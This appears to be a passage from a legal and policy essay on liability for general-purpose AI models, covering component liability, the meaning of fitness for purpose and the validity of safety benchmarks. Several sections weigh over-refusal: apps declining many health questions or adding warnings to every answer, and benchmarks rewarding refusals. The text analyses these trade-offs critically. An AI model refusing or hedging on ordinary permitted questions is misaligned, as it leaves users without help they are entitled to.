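An integrator usually gives its instructions in a system prompt, a text that the software adds to every conversation. The prompt is part of the app's design, so it hardly matters whether it also counts as instructions to the component's manufacturer. It may not, because the start-up writes it for the model rather than for the provider's staff. If the start-up's prompt told the model to reassure patients and avoid sending them to hospital, the provider has a good defence. If the prompt told the model to send everyone with chest pain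 to hospital, and the model failed to do so in one conversation out of fifty, the fault lies in the component and both companies are liable.

The House of Lords made a similar distinction in the mink food case, where the buyer supplied the recipe but the seller chose the toxic ingredient.

Suppose the prompt was sensible, but the start-up added no separate check for warning signs and the model often mistakes unusual heart attacks for indigestion. The provider could argue that using a general-purpose model for medical advice was a design decision. If courts accepted this defence, it would protect nearly every provider, because an integrator always chooses the use. Recital 53 weighs against it, because it provides for the manufacturers of the component and of the finished product to be liable together when a defective component causes the damage. A court should therefore ask the provider to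 show that the model was sound and that the app's design made it dangerous. This would be especially hard for a provider that knew about both the medical purpose and the weakness.

### Control after the sale

A provider that runs its model on its own computers keeps control of it under Article 4(5) because it can still update the model, unlike a bolt maker, which loses control of its bolts when it delivers them.

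Because of this control, the provider loses a defence. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market, but Article 11(2) removes that defence if the defect is due to software within their control. If the provider updates the model in March and the new version handles chest pain worse, the provider cannot avoid liability by showing that the model it sold in January was sound.

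The March update can make the start-up liable too, although the start-up neither wrote nor tested it. In Recital 50's example, a smart television is advertised with a video app that the owner has to download from another company's website. If a defect later appears in the app, the manufacturers of the television and the app are both liable. A start-up that lets the provider update the model is in a similar position. It can reduce the risk by staying on a fixed version and testing each replacement before switching, but it can stay on that version only until the provider retires it.

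If the start-up downloads the model and runs its own copy, the provider is still liable for defects the file had at release, unless the exemption for non-commercial open-source software applies. However, the provider may have no way to alter the copy afterwards. If the start-up then designs its app to keep learning from patients' ratings, it is responsible for any fault that develops this way. The European Law Institute observes that faults from continued learning typically result from the product's design, and here the start-up chose that design.

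### When the integrator changes the model

Integrators often fine-tune a model on their own data. Article 8(2) treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, as a manufacturer of that product. The start-up in Case C is already the manufacturer of its app, so the rule matters more for a company that fine-tunes a model and sells the result to app makers. It also matters to the model's original provider. Bertuzzi expects the provider to argue that someone else's modification caused the defect. He notes that the principle typically applies to finished products but that courts could extend it to components.

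A company that modifies a model becomes its manufacturer under Article 8(2) only if the modification takes place outside the provider's control. If the company uploads its data to the provider's own fine-tuning service, the provider has authorised the change, which Article 4(5) counts as control, so the company does not become a manufacturer. Changes to a model that anyone may download and alter are harder to classify, because the licence also authorises them. A court would probably require more specific consent, since treating every such licence as control would make the provider liable for alterations it never saw.

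#### A change of purpose when the purpose is open

Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is not substantial under Article 4(18) if the manufacturer foresaw it in its first risk assessment. Few manufacturers would have foreseen, for example, that someone would turn a lawnmower into a racing kart.

A general-purpose model has no single purpose for another company to change. Training it to answer medical questions arguably narrows its purpose, but if the provider's risk assessment mentioned that customers would adapt the model for health advice, the change was foreseen and so would not be substantial, however dangerous the result.

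A broad assessment helps a provider that updates its own app. But when a customer modifies the model, a broad assessment can keep the customer from counting as a manufacturer, which leaves the provider with more of the liability. Keeping the assessment narrow to avoid this liability would be risky, because courts judge defectiveness by what was reasonably foreseeable, and a suspiciously short assessment would be poor evidence of care.

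Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, reach a different test by treating the AI Act as the relevant safety law. They argue that a company whose changes make it a new provider under that Act should automatically be a manufacturer under the Directive, as long as it meets the Directive's other conditions. This would give companies one definition to follow. But the AI Act defines a substantial modification by reference to the conformity assessment that high-risk systems undergo before sale. General-purpose models do not undergo that assessment, so Hacker and Holweg have to extend the definition by analogy.

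Under their test, a company that changes a model becomes a new provider if the change uses at least a third as much computing power as it took to train the original, a threshold that the Commission's AI Office had proposed. It also becomes one if a structured review of the change's consequences reveals a major new risk. The review is necessary because few companies would reach the computing threshold, and even a little fine-tuning can make a model behave badly in unexpected ways. The table gives their conclusions for common changes.

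| Change | New provider and manufacturer? |
|---|---|
| Writing a system prompt | Usually not, unless the prompt introduces a major risk |
| Letting the model search the company's ordinary documents | No |
| Light fine-tuning | Usually not, unless the review finds a new danger |
| Fine-tuning on biased or risky data | Yes, even with little computing power |
| Training the model on people's ratings of its answers | Yes |
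| Training a smaller model to imitate it | Yes, because the result is a new model |

#### Tracing the error

Hacker and Holweg would divide liability by testing the original model against the modified one. Suppose testers give both versions 1,000 descriptions of heart attacks. If the original misses three and the start-up's version misses 40, most of the danger came from the start-up's changes. If both miss about 40, the original model already had the weakness. The testers need a copy of the original model, so Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary public repository where providers could deposit one.

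The method helps divide the cost between the companies, but it does not free the start-up from the patient's claim. Even if all 40 errors came from the original model, Article 8(1) makes the start-up liable for its defective component. The original model also needs a fair test, because a provider could make it look safe by using a careful prompt that it never recommended to customers.

### Changing the purpose under the AI Act

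Under Article 25(1)(c) of the AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a personnel department that uses ChatGPT to assess a few job applicants. In their view, the employer immediately becomes a provider of a high-risk system, even if staff check every result.

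The start-up in Case C is a provider even without this rule, because it built a new system on a model instead of giving someone else's system a new use. Its app would probably be high-risk if medical device law required an outside body to certify it.

When Article 25(1) applies, the original company stops being the provider of that system. It must still cooperate and supply the information the new provider needs, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The AI Act thus moves the main duties to the new provider, whereas the Directive lets the victim sue both companies. The provider in Case C could have no duties under the high-risk rules and still owe the patient €300,000.

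### The American rule for parts and materials

American law protects suppliers more. Under section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the maker of a component is liable for harm caused by a defect in the component itself. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design and that integration made the product defective, causing the harm. A supplier of sound parts or materials is therefore generally not liable for another company's bad design.

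The best-known example is the jaw joint implants that Vitek, a Texan company, made in the 1980s using Teflon, a plastic from the chemical company DuPont. Chewing broke the Teflon into fragments, and the body's reaction to them destroyed bone. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont.

DuPont had told Vitek that it made Teflon for industrial uses and had not tested it for implants. In *In re TMJ Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1996), a federal appeals court ruled for DuPont, as other appeals courts had done. Teflon was safe in many products, and Vitek had chosen to use it in a jaw implant. The judges thought a supplier could not become an expert in everything its customers might make. Some suppliers had stopped selling materials to implant makers, and in 1998 Congress passed a law protecting most of those that remained.

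In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the suit over a 14-year-old's suicide, a federal judge in the Middle District of Florida applied the component rule to a language model. The boy's mother claimed that Google was liable as the maker of a component of Character.AI. The judge noted that Google would not be a supplier if the start-up had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But the mother also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and supplied specialised computing power that the app could not exist without.

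The judge found these allegations sufficient for the claim to proceed. She contrasted them with an earlier case in which designing car seats with the carmaker was not enough to make a company a substantial participant. The parties settled, so no court decided whether Google had supplied a defective component. On the judge's reasoning, a provider that only sells standard access would be harder to sue than one whose engineers help build the app.

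### Is a model more like Teflon or a brake system?

Providers have good reasons to prefer the comparison with Teflon. They sell the same model to thousands of companies and cannot learn medicine, aviation and tax law well enough to check every product. The start-up knows its patients, writes the prompt and can test the finished app. If providers had to pay for every integrator's mistakes, they might refuse to supply medical companies at all, as some material suppliers did with implant makers. Hacker and Holweg also think that the provider generally should not be responsible for risks that arise solely from how a customer uses the model.

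But DuPont did not design Teflon to work in a jaw, whereas a model provider trains its model to respond to questions, including medical ones, and decides how readily it gives advice or suggests seeing a doctor. A brake manufacturer similarly determines how its brakes respond when a driver presses the pedal. Unlike DuPont or the brake manufacturer, a provider that hosts its model can also change the model's behaviour in every customer's product after the sale. Hacker and Holweg argue for regulating the source because one developer can often fix a problem more cheaply than a thousand integrators.

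The comparison with brakes has a weakness too. A carmaker orders brakes for a particular car and tells the supplier the car's weight and top speed, but most integrators give the model provider no such specification. A change to the model that suits one customer can also harm another. For example, a model that tells everyone who mentions chest pain to go to hospital would suit the symptom app but irritate a novelist.

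Which comparison fits better depends on the failure. A model that urges users to kill themselves is dangerous in almost any product, and the provider is best placed to prevent it. A model that misses an unusual heart attack is dangerous mainly in an app that invites patients to rely on it, so the integrator bears more of the responsibility. In Case C the provider knew about the app, but that alone would not be enough to make it liable in the United States, where DuPont was not held liable even though it knew what Vitek was making. The patient's case against the provider is stronger if the provider also advertised the model's medical ability or helped to write the prompt.

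The Directive does not exempt materials with many uses, and it expressly covers raw materials. Under it, DuPont could still argue that its Teflon was not defective, or that the defect came from the implant's design, but it would have to prove the latter.

### Who pays in the end?

Once the patient has his money, the companies can dispute who should bear the cost. Article 14 leaves this to national law. Suppose the start-up pays the €300,000 and a court holds the provider two-thirds responsible. The start-up could recover €200,000, unless its contract limits the provider's liability. Article 15 forbids such limits only on liability to the injured person. If the contract validly caps the provider's liability at one year's fees, say €20,000, the start-up would bear the remaining €280,000.

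If the patient sues the provider instead, the cap does not protect the provider, which has to pay the €300,000. It can then claim €100,000 from the start-up, or the full €300,000 if the start-up promised in the contract to reimburse such losses. If the start-up is bankrupt, the provider may recover nothing.

Article 12(2) of the EU's Product Liability Directive lets a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product agree not to claim against that firm if the software is defective. The firm must have fewer than 50 employees and meet a financial limit, counting any companies linked to it. The rule would help a small firm that supplies voice software to a carmaker, but not the start-up in Case C, which is the integrator. A model provider could benefit if it was small when it put the model on the market, even if it has since grown.

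Bertuzzi reports that large AI companies might ask their customers for the same waiver. An integrator could object that legislators deliberately reserved the waiver for small firms, while a provider could reply that Article 14 leaves all other recourse to national law. The outcome may depend on national rules on unfair terms between businesses, which vary by country. Bertuzzi also expects small businesses to bear the cost of large suppliers' defects in many cases. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter told him that developers should negotiate promises of reimbursement where they can and consider insurance for the remaining risk.

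The Directive does not cover the start-up's lost customers or failed launch, so the start-up would have to claim for them in contract. It told the provider what the app was for before buying, as the particular-purpose rule in sales law requires. Even if a court applied that rule to a model, the start-up would have to show that it relied on the provider's judgment, and a contract that makes customers responsible for checking suitability is strong evidence that it did not.

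## What could fitness for purpose mean without a fixed purpose?

The start-up in Case C can complain that the model was unfit only if fitness means something for a product with no single purpose. No court has had to say what it means. Six answers are plausible, and they would give the start-up and the woman in Case A very different rights. Engineers and scholars defend some of these answers for AI. The others are constructed by applying an existing legal or engineering rule to models.

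### Fitness for use in engineering

The American engineer Joseph Juran, whose *Quality Control Handbook* first appeared in 1951, made "fitness for use" one of the best-known definitions of quality. In his view, a product can meet the factory's specification perfectly and still be poor, because quality depends on how well it serves the people who use it. By this definition, a general-purpose model would be judged separately for each use, so the same model could be excellent for drafting emails and poor for checking medicines.

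The international standard ISO 9000 instead defines quality as the degree to which a thing's characteristics fulfil requirements. A need or expectation counts as a requirement if it is stated, generally taken for granted, or obligatory. The law makes a similar division, in which buyers state particular purposes, common purposes are taken for granted, and safety is obligatory. The ISO definition also allows requirements that don't depend on any one purpose, such as accurate documentation.

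In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued that debates about AI ethics skipped whether the products worked at all. They collected 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology reportedly caused harm. They also described a Michigan system that wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. They found no satisfactory definition of a working product. Fitness for the intended use fails as a definition because some intended uses are impossible, such as detecting criminality from a face. Judging a product by its vendor's claims also fails, because the vendor can choose a specification that doesn't solve the customer's problem. So they classified the ways AI fails instead.

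That argument reflects the AI systems of its time. Most of their examples had one task, and they could say of such a system that it should not be on the market if it doesn't work. They also thought that commentators exaggerated what large language models could do. Four years later, Ramakrishnan (2026) wrote in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that such models had arguably overtaken all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

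The law has also changed since 2022, when Raji and colleagues reported that defective software had never led to an American product liability verdict. The Directive now names software as a product. Their question is still worth asking, but it is harder to answer for a model that does most things well and a few badly. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which reprinted their classification, noted that some failures may appear only in real use.

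### Only applications can be fit

On the most sceptical view, nobody can call a model fit or unfit until someone has built something with it. The best-known version of this view concerns safety. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) uses the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the linked web page, which isn't part of the model's input. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in tools such as email scanners.

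Wang and colleagues make a similar argument about regulation. A rule for a general-purpose model has to leave out the details that make each use dangerous, so it relies on technical features such as the computing power used in training. Such rules are also easy to avoid. When the EU regulated crops modified with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to causing random mutations with radiation and chemicals, which may be just as risky.

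In Case C, this view would mean judging only the symptom app. Case A is harder for the view because the chat app is an application whose purpose is as open as the model's, so moving the question from the model to the application does not answer it. A defender would have to treat "answering questions about medicines" as a separate application that the provider supplies, whether or not the provider advertises it.

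The phishing argument also depends on missing context, but little was missing in Case A. A pharmacist who heard the same question would have warned the woman. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude overreliance on medical advice from their argument and accept that studying models makes sense for that problem. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are wrong regardless of how they are used. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it.

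A defender can still answer, correctly, that every test of a model tests it in some use, with some prompt. But a weakness that reappears in a thousand companies' products is most naturally attributed to the model they share. Wang and colleagues allow model-level rules as a last resort, if regulating uses is impractical, the risk is severe and comes from the technology itself, and the rules do more good than harm.

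### Fit for every common use

The consumer rules described earlier come close to the opposite view, since they require a chat app to suit the purposes people normally use such apps for. Applying the same standard to a model on its own is an extrapolation from those rules and isn't an established position.

The standard is appealing because providers charge for a wide range of abilities and know better than their subscribers what their models do badly. In Case A, it would require reliable answers about common medicines, because people ask about them every day. In Case C, it would apply even if the start-up had said nothing about its plans, as long as companies commonly build health apps on such models.

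The difficulty is partly arithmetical. Suppose a model has 50 common uses and a 98 per cent chance of being good enough for each, independently of the others. The chance that it is good enough for all of them is:

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

With 200 common uses, the chance of passing falls below 2 per cent. A model could therefore improve in every respect and still become less likely to pass, because people had found more uses for it.

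The standard is less harsh if a court limits the remedy to the use that failed. A model that is unfit for one of 50 uses is fit for customers who wanted the other 49, and a provider can disclose the weak use in advance. But someone still has to define "good enough" for each of the 50 uses.

### Fit within a declared domain

Makers of automated vehicles declare an operational design domain rather than promise that their cars can drive anywhere. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines this as the operating conditions that a driving system or feature is specifically designed for. *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018), a report for the American road safety regulator, divides these conditions into six groups, including road infrastructure, weather and the objects a car may meet. For example, one car might drive itself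 only in motorway traffic jams, and another only at low speed on a fixed shuttle route.

International rules now rely on this idea. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the draft UN regulation required manufacturers to describe their system's geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the rules in June, and that automated systems must drive at least as well as a competent human. A manufacturer can meet that standard on dry motorways without showing how its system performs on icy mountain roads.

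Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed such domains for general-purpose models. She thought that nobody could assess a model's risks across an unlimited number of applications, and she pointed out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than "generic" vehicles. A company would therefore assess the risks of each intended use separately, covering the people involved, how harm could arise and which groups it might affect.

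*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed version of this idea for AI agents. A bank would claim that a particular agent works reliably under four stated conditions: its degree of autonomy, its domain, the kinds of action it may take and the controls around it. The paper lists 52 possible uses in finance and 12 classes of action, from reading data to creating further agents. A claim fails if the agent carries on after leaving its domain, or if a promised control is not actually in operation. It lapses if someone changes the model in a way that could alter the behaviour the bank tested.

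The essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* goes further and calls a model unsafe if its developer releases it without a verified statement of what people can safely use it for. Its example is a metal rod that a manufacturer rates for a certain load and temperature. One reader objected that the rod is equally strong whether or not anyone has rated it. That is true, but fitness is also about what a buyer may rely on, and a car maker that installs an unrated rod takes a risk even if the rod holds.

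In Case A, the provider would have to either declare questions about drug combinations within the domain and meet a standard for them, or declare them outside it and make the app decline them. In Case C, the start-up could check before buying whether the domain included symptom advice. If it did not, the start-up would have to test the model for that use itself or choose another model.

#### Where does a domain of language end?

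Engineers can describe limits for roads and weather, but often not for conversation. Someone who takes a certain heart medicine and asks for a breakfast recipe with grapefruit has unknowingly asked a medical question, because grapefruit interferes with some drugs. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) warns that defining the permitted inputs is often difficult even for a single application. It cites a study in which a language model read a description of several coin flips and had to determine which side faced up at the end. Descriptions with more flips fell outside the domain. That limit can be set by counting flips, but there is no similar way to measure how medical a question is.

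Vehicle engineering also has a category that resembles a general-purpose model. Under *Road Vehicles*, the international standard on these domains, a car with the highest level of automation has an unlimited domain because it can drive everywhere. A provider that advertises one app for everything is in effect declaring an unlimited domain. Hsu and colleagues see a similar problem with the platforms on which bank staff build their own agents. They think a single reliability claim for a whole platform would be too broad to mean anything. They would claim only that the platform keeps its agents within limits, for example by blocking certain actions in software, which doesn't show whether the agents do good work.

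Still, a domain can be useful without exact boundaries. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes that such domains always approximate the real world, yet the EU's aviation safety agency has extended the idea to any AI-based system. A model provider could begin with a few uses where mistakes are dangerous, test the model on them, declare them, and state that it gives no assurance about the rest. This would still miss the grapefruit question, but it would catch many direct questions about drug combinations.

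### A minimum of safety in every foreseeable use

A standard could also require only that the model meet a minimum level of safety in every use its provider should foresee. A model could write bad poetry and give poor tax advice and still pass. Among existing laws, the Directive's defect test comes closest to this, though it applies to products and the courts have not turned it into a fixed minimum for models.

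Khlaaf explains why safety can be considered separately from purpose. A system can do exactly what its designers intended and still hurt someone, so she distinguishes what a system must achieve from the harm it must not cause. For example, an automated car must move into the correct lane before a turn, but it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another driver to brake or swerve sharply. The second requirement would apply wherever the car was going.

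Ramakrishnan proposes something similar for American negligence law, which he prefers to product liability for general-purpose models because it is more flexible. If a model's behaviour resembled a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance, the injured person could go before a jury without further proof that the developer had been careless. He takes this from the malfunction doctrine in product liability, under which a failure can itself be evidence of a defect. Hsu and colleagues use minimum standards differently, denying any reliability claim to an agent that fails one, however good its average results.

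In Case A, a model would fail the minimum if it gave a plain yes to a dangerous and well-known combination. In Case C, it would fail if it dismissed typical signs of a heart attack, whatever app it was in. Unlike the standard for common uses, the minimum does not require the app to explain the medicine well or choose the best treatment. The app could meet the minimum by telling the user to see a pharmacist or call an ambulance.

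As with the Directive's test, a judge would still need to know what kind of question the user asked, except in the clearest cases. But the danger is often the same whatever the user's purpose. A wrong dose can harm whoever takes it, whether a patient, a parent or a student nurse asked about it.

A harder problem is that a model can meet the minimum by being useless. A model that refused every health question would never give a wrong dose, but it would leave some people worse informed. Judges or regulators would therefore have to count the good answers that a precaution prevents, as they would when comparing designs. Meeting a very low minimum, on the other hand, shows little about whether a model is fit for purpose. One reader of the essay about the metal rod praised early tests suggesting that GPT-4 was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways, but compared them to proof that a car's entertainment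 system will never drive the car off a cliff.

### Fit to build on

A company that buys access to a model may care less about the model's own answers than about whether it can build a dependable product with it. Fitness could then mean that the model comes with accurate documentation, keeps behaving as it did when the customer tested it, and follows the customer's instructions. This definition is assembled from several engineering and legal ideas. The AI Act already requires most providers of general-purpose models to give integrators documentation about a model's abilities and limits, but it does not require them to promise that the model suits the integrator's product.

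Amazon's facial recognition service shows how bad documentation can mislead customers. Raji and colleagues recount that in 2018 a civil liberties group used the service's default confidence setting to compare photographs of members of the US Congress with a database of police mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that police should require at least 95 per cent confidence before accepting a match, but its own promotion had used 80 or 85 per cent, and its advice to use a higher figure was in manuals that customers did not read. At least one police department said it had not known it needed to change the setting.

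Stability matters because, for Hsu and colleagues, each reliability claim applies to a particular version of the model. If the provider quietly replaces that version, an integrator's months of testing are no longer evidence about the product it is selling. Wang and colleagues add that once a company has fine-tuned a model or built it into an application, nobody can cleanly separate the result into its original parts. Records of each version and change would at least help a court trace the cause of a failure.

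In Case C, the start-up could demand the model's known error rates on symptoms, a fixed version, notice before the provider retired it, and evidence that the model follows an instruction to tell people with chest pain to go to hospital. The standard doesn't help the woman in Case A, because she isn't building anything.

This standard also doesn't test how good the model is. A provider could meet it with a dangerous model that is perfectly documented and stays stable for years. That may be acceptable between businesses, because an integrator that knows about a weakness can add a safeguard or decline to use the model. But the documentation is no defence against a patient who never saw it, so the standard can only supplement one that protects the public.

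### Safe behaviour at the limits

Even if nobody can list everything a model will have to do, its provider could still promise that the model will decline, ask a question or say it is unsure when a request is too hard for it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which discusses assistants in fields such as medicine and aviation, recommends as a design principle that models ask or abstain rather than make confident errors when much is at stake. Defining fitness for purpose this way goes beyond that recommendation and is an interpretation.

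Vehicle engineers already require something like this. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* says that developers must show that a vehicle drives safely within its conditions, detects when they no longer hold and then reaches a safe state. Thorn and colleagues list ways to reach a safe state, such as handing control to a person, stopping in the lane, pulling over or continuing at a lower speed. Similarly, a chat app might send the user to a pharmacist, decline to answer, or answer only the part of the question it can answer reliably. Hsu and colleagues would also test agents for this kind of response. For example, a market research agent should refuse to issue a margin call, which is a demand that an investor put up more money.

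Under this standard, a provider does not need a separate rule for each new use, as long as the model recognises when a use is new or too difficult. In Case A, the app might ask which blood thinner the woman takes, or tell her to check with a pharmacist before taking anything. In Case C, it might ask the patient whether the pain spreads to his arm, and send him to hospital if the answers left any doubt.

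But the model in Case A expressed no uncertainty, and a model that could always tell when it was wrong would rarely give wrong answers. A language model can't detect its own ignorance as reliably as a car can detect rain. A provider can partly avoid this problem by choosing subjects in advance, such as drug combinations, and having the app check the model's answers or decline the questions, however confident the model is.

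Declining to answer also has drawbacks. In the invented pharmacy test, the app got two of 1,000 questions wrong. If it declined 20 questions, including those two, 18 people would lose a correct answer so that two could avoid a dangerous one, which seems a good trade for medicines. If it declined 500, most users would go elsewhere. Attaching a warning to every answer would withhold no answers, but it hardly counts as recognising a limit. Hsu and colleagues cite research showing that people who supervise a competent machine become slow and approve its work by reflex. Users who read "ask a professional" under every reply, including recipes, will probably learn to ignore it in the same way.

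### Which meanings the law can use

| Meaning | Quality law | The Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Only applications can be fit | Resembles *Balmoral*, which left a very versatile material to the particular-purpose rule | Conflicts with liability for defective components |
| Fit for every common use | Close to the consumer rules on normal purposes | Demands too much, because the test is safety and not usefulness |
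| Fit within a declared domain | Suits a promise to a business; a consumer must separately accept each shortfall under EU rules | Carries weight if the software keeps to the domain, but little if only the terms mention it |
| A minimum of safety | Covers only part of satisfactory quality | The closest match |
| Fit to build on | Suits contracts between providers and integrators | Matters indirectly, when a fault in the model causes a defect in the finished product |
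| Safe behaviour at the limits | Useful, but a service that often declines may be a poor one | One of the product's characteristics, which a court must consider |

Some of these meanings depend on each other. If a model answers questions outside its declared domain, the declaration is only a warning. A model that declines at its limits also needs a declared domain to show which questions it should answer. Vehicle makers have to provide both. Together, the two would let a model provider make honest, testable promises about a few uses, with a minimum of safety for all the others.

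The view that only applications can be fit for purpose can be part of this combination if its defenders accept a few exceptions. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept exceptions for content that is harmful in any context. A court could add an exception for advice that is dangerous to whoever follows it, and judge everything else use by use.

Declared domains fit less easily with the duty to suit every common use. If a chat app declined all questions about medicines, the woman in Case A would probably not have been injured, and she would have no claim under the Directive. Other subscribers could still complain that apps of this kind normally answer such questions. To prevent those complaints in the EU, the provider would need subscribers' separate acceptance of the gap. It may hesitate to ask for this if competitors' apps answer the same questions without a warning.

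In Case C, the combination could lead to different outcomes for the start-up's claim and the patient's. Suppose the provider had told the start-up in writing that symptom advice was outside the model's domain, but the model still gave it. The start-up's contract claim would probably fail, because it would find it hard to claim that it had relied on the provider's judgment. The patient would not have agreed to any domain, so he could still argue that the model falls below the minimum because it tells people with chest pain to treat it as indigestion, in a use the provider knew about.

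## What evaluation evidence would show that a model is safe enough?

A minimum safety standard protects people only if someone can check whether a model meets it. Providers, universities and specialist companies run evaluations, which are structured tests ranging from sets of exam questions to trials with real users. Few of the published scores are relevant to Case A, in which a chat app told a woman on blood thinners that she could add a common painkiller. To find relevant tests, a provider has to write down what it wants to prove and then work out what evidence would prove it.

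### From the claim to the test

Suppose the provider wants to claim that wrong answers to medicine questions injure fewer than one user in 100,000 each year. The number of injuries depends on how many such questions a user asks, how often the answer is dangerously wrong, and how often a dangerous answer leads to an injury. If a user asks ten medicine questions a year and one dangerous answer in 200 causes an injury, the app can afford one dangerous answer in 5,000:

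10 × 1/5,000 × 1/200 = 1/100,000

Each of these figures needs its own evidence. The provider can count the questions in its usage data, and pharmacists can mark a sample of answers. But only a study of people can show how many of them act on a bad answer, and a wrong guess about that would change the rest of the calculation. For example, if one dangerous answer in 20 causes an injury, the app can give at most one dangerous answer in every 50,000.

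A narrow claim also restores some of the advantages testers had with older AI systems. Wang and colleagues list three properties that people expect of an evaluation: it has a clear target, it covers the system's intended uses, and other evaluators can reproduce the result. The claim about medicines makes the first two possible, but only for one use. The provider would need separate claims and evaluations for electrical repairs and for deleting files.

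### Do the tests measure safety?

Validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A written exam on road signs is a valid test of whether someone knows the signs, but not of whether they can park.

Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. About 12 per cent took all their questions from whatever data were easy to get. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, and about half offered evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure.

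In a mathematics exam that pupils sit without a calculator, the examiners choose numbers that are easy to multiply by hand, so a model's score does not predict how well it will handle larger ones. Medical exam questions could mislead in a similar way, because they supply every fact the candidate needs, whereas a patient may forget to mention some of her medicines.

Bean and colleagues looked mainly at tests of ability. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 81 per cent tested only for known risks and 79 per cent relied mainly or solely on pass rates. A plain pass rate counts an answer that could kill someone the same as one that is mildly offensive. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

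#### Tests that disagree

If two tests measure the same thing, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings on 48 of them. Tests of abilities such as reasoning mostly agreed with one another. Tests of safety often did not, and for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, some pairs of rankings were almost unrelated or negatively correlated. A word like "bias" may cover several different things, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety tests are badly made. But a buyer who sees only a test's label cannot tell which of these things it measures.

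Tests that used a language model to mark free-form answers agreed with one another more than tests of the same concept did, so the scoring method sometimes mattered more than the subject. In one well-known bias test, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on this test matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. This is often the only bias test companies report for a new commercial model.

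Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, isolated the effect of scoring. They took five safety benchmarks, all derived from major providers' usage policies, and combined every question set with every scoring method on 13 openly available models. Each model answered each question once, and all five methods scored the same answers. These are the results for the questions from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions:

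| Scoring method | What it counts as unsafe | Answers rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer to the question | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | An answer that does not refuse and is specific and convincing | About 45% |
| HarmEval | An answer that raises an ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A high degree of compliance with a request that breaks the policy | About 29% |
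| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | About 12% |

A provider could correctly publish a figure of 12 per cent, and a claimant's expert a figure of 97 per cent, for the same answers. The safest and most dangerous models kept their places in the ranking, but those in the middle moved a lot. Meditron3, fine-tuned by its developers for a special field, shifted by six places out of 13 depending on the combination of scoring method and question set. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call their comparison of scoring methods with question sets suggestive because 13 models are a small sample, but the gap between 12 and 97 per cent does not depend on that comparison.

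These benchmarks mostly test whether a model helps with requests that a provider forbids. The woman in Case A asked for nothing forbidden, and she should have received a warning rather than a refusal. A test that rewards refusals can even give the wrong app the higher score. Desai and colleagues found that models which scored well on refusing dangerous requests tended to score badly on answering harmless ones that looked dangerous, so a provider needs to report both scores.

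Safety benchmarks also have practical faults. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* reports that only 39 per cent of the code repositories for 31 safety benchmarks ran without modification. Laboratories that repair the same code differently may run different tests under the same name. A review under the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites, found nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking, including poor incentives and the risk that developers game the tests.

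### How many conversations are enough?

Even a valid test covers a limited number of conversations. Suppose an app fails with probability *p* in each conversation, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* conversations without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate at which that flawless run would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. The limit is where

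(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 flawless conversations, the app might still fail 3 per cent of the time. The table shows how many flawless conversations a provider needs to support various claims.

| Claimed failure rate | One use | Twenty uses, each tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 6,000 |
| Below 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 300,000 |
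| Below 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 | 3 million |
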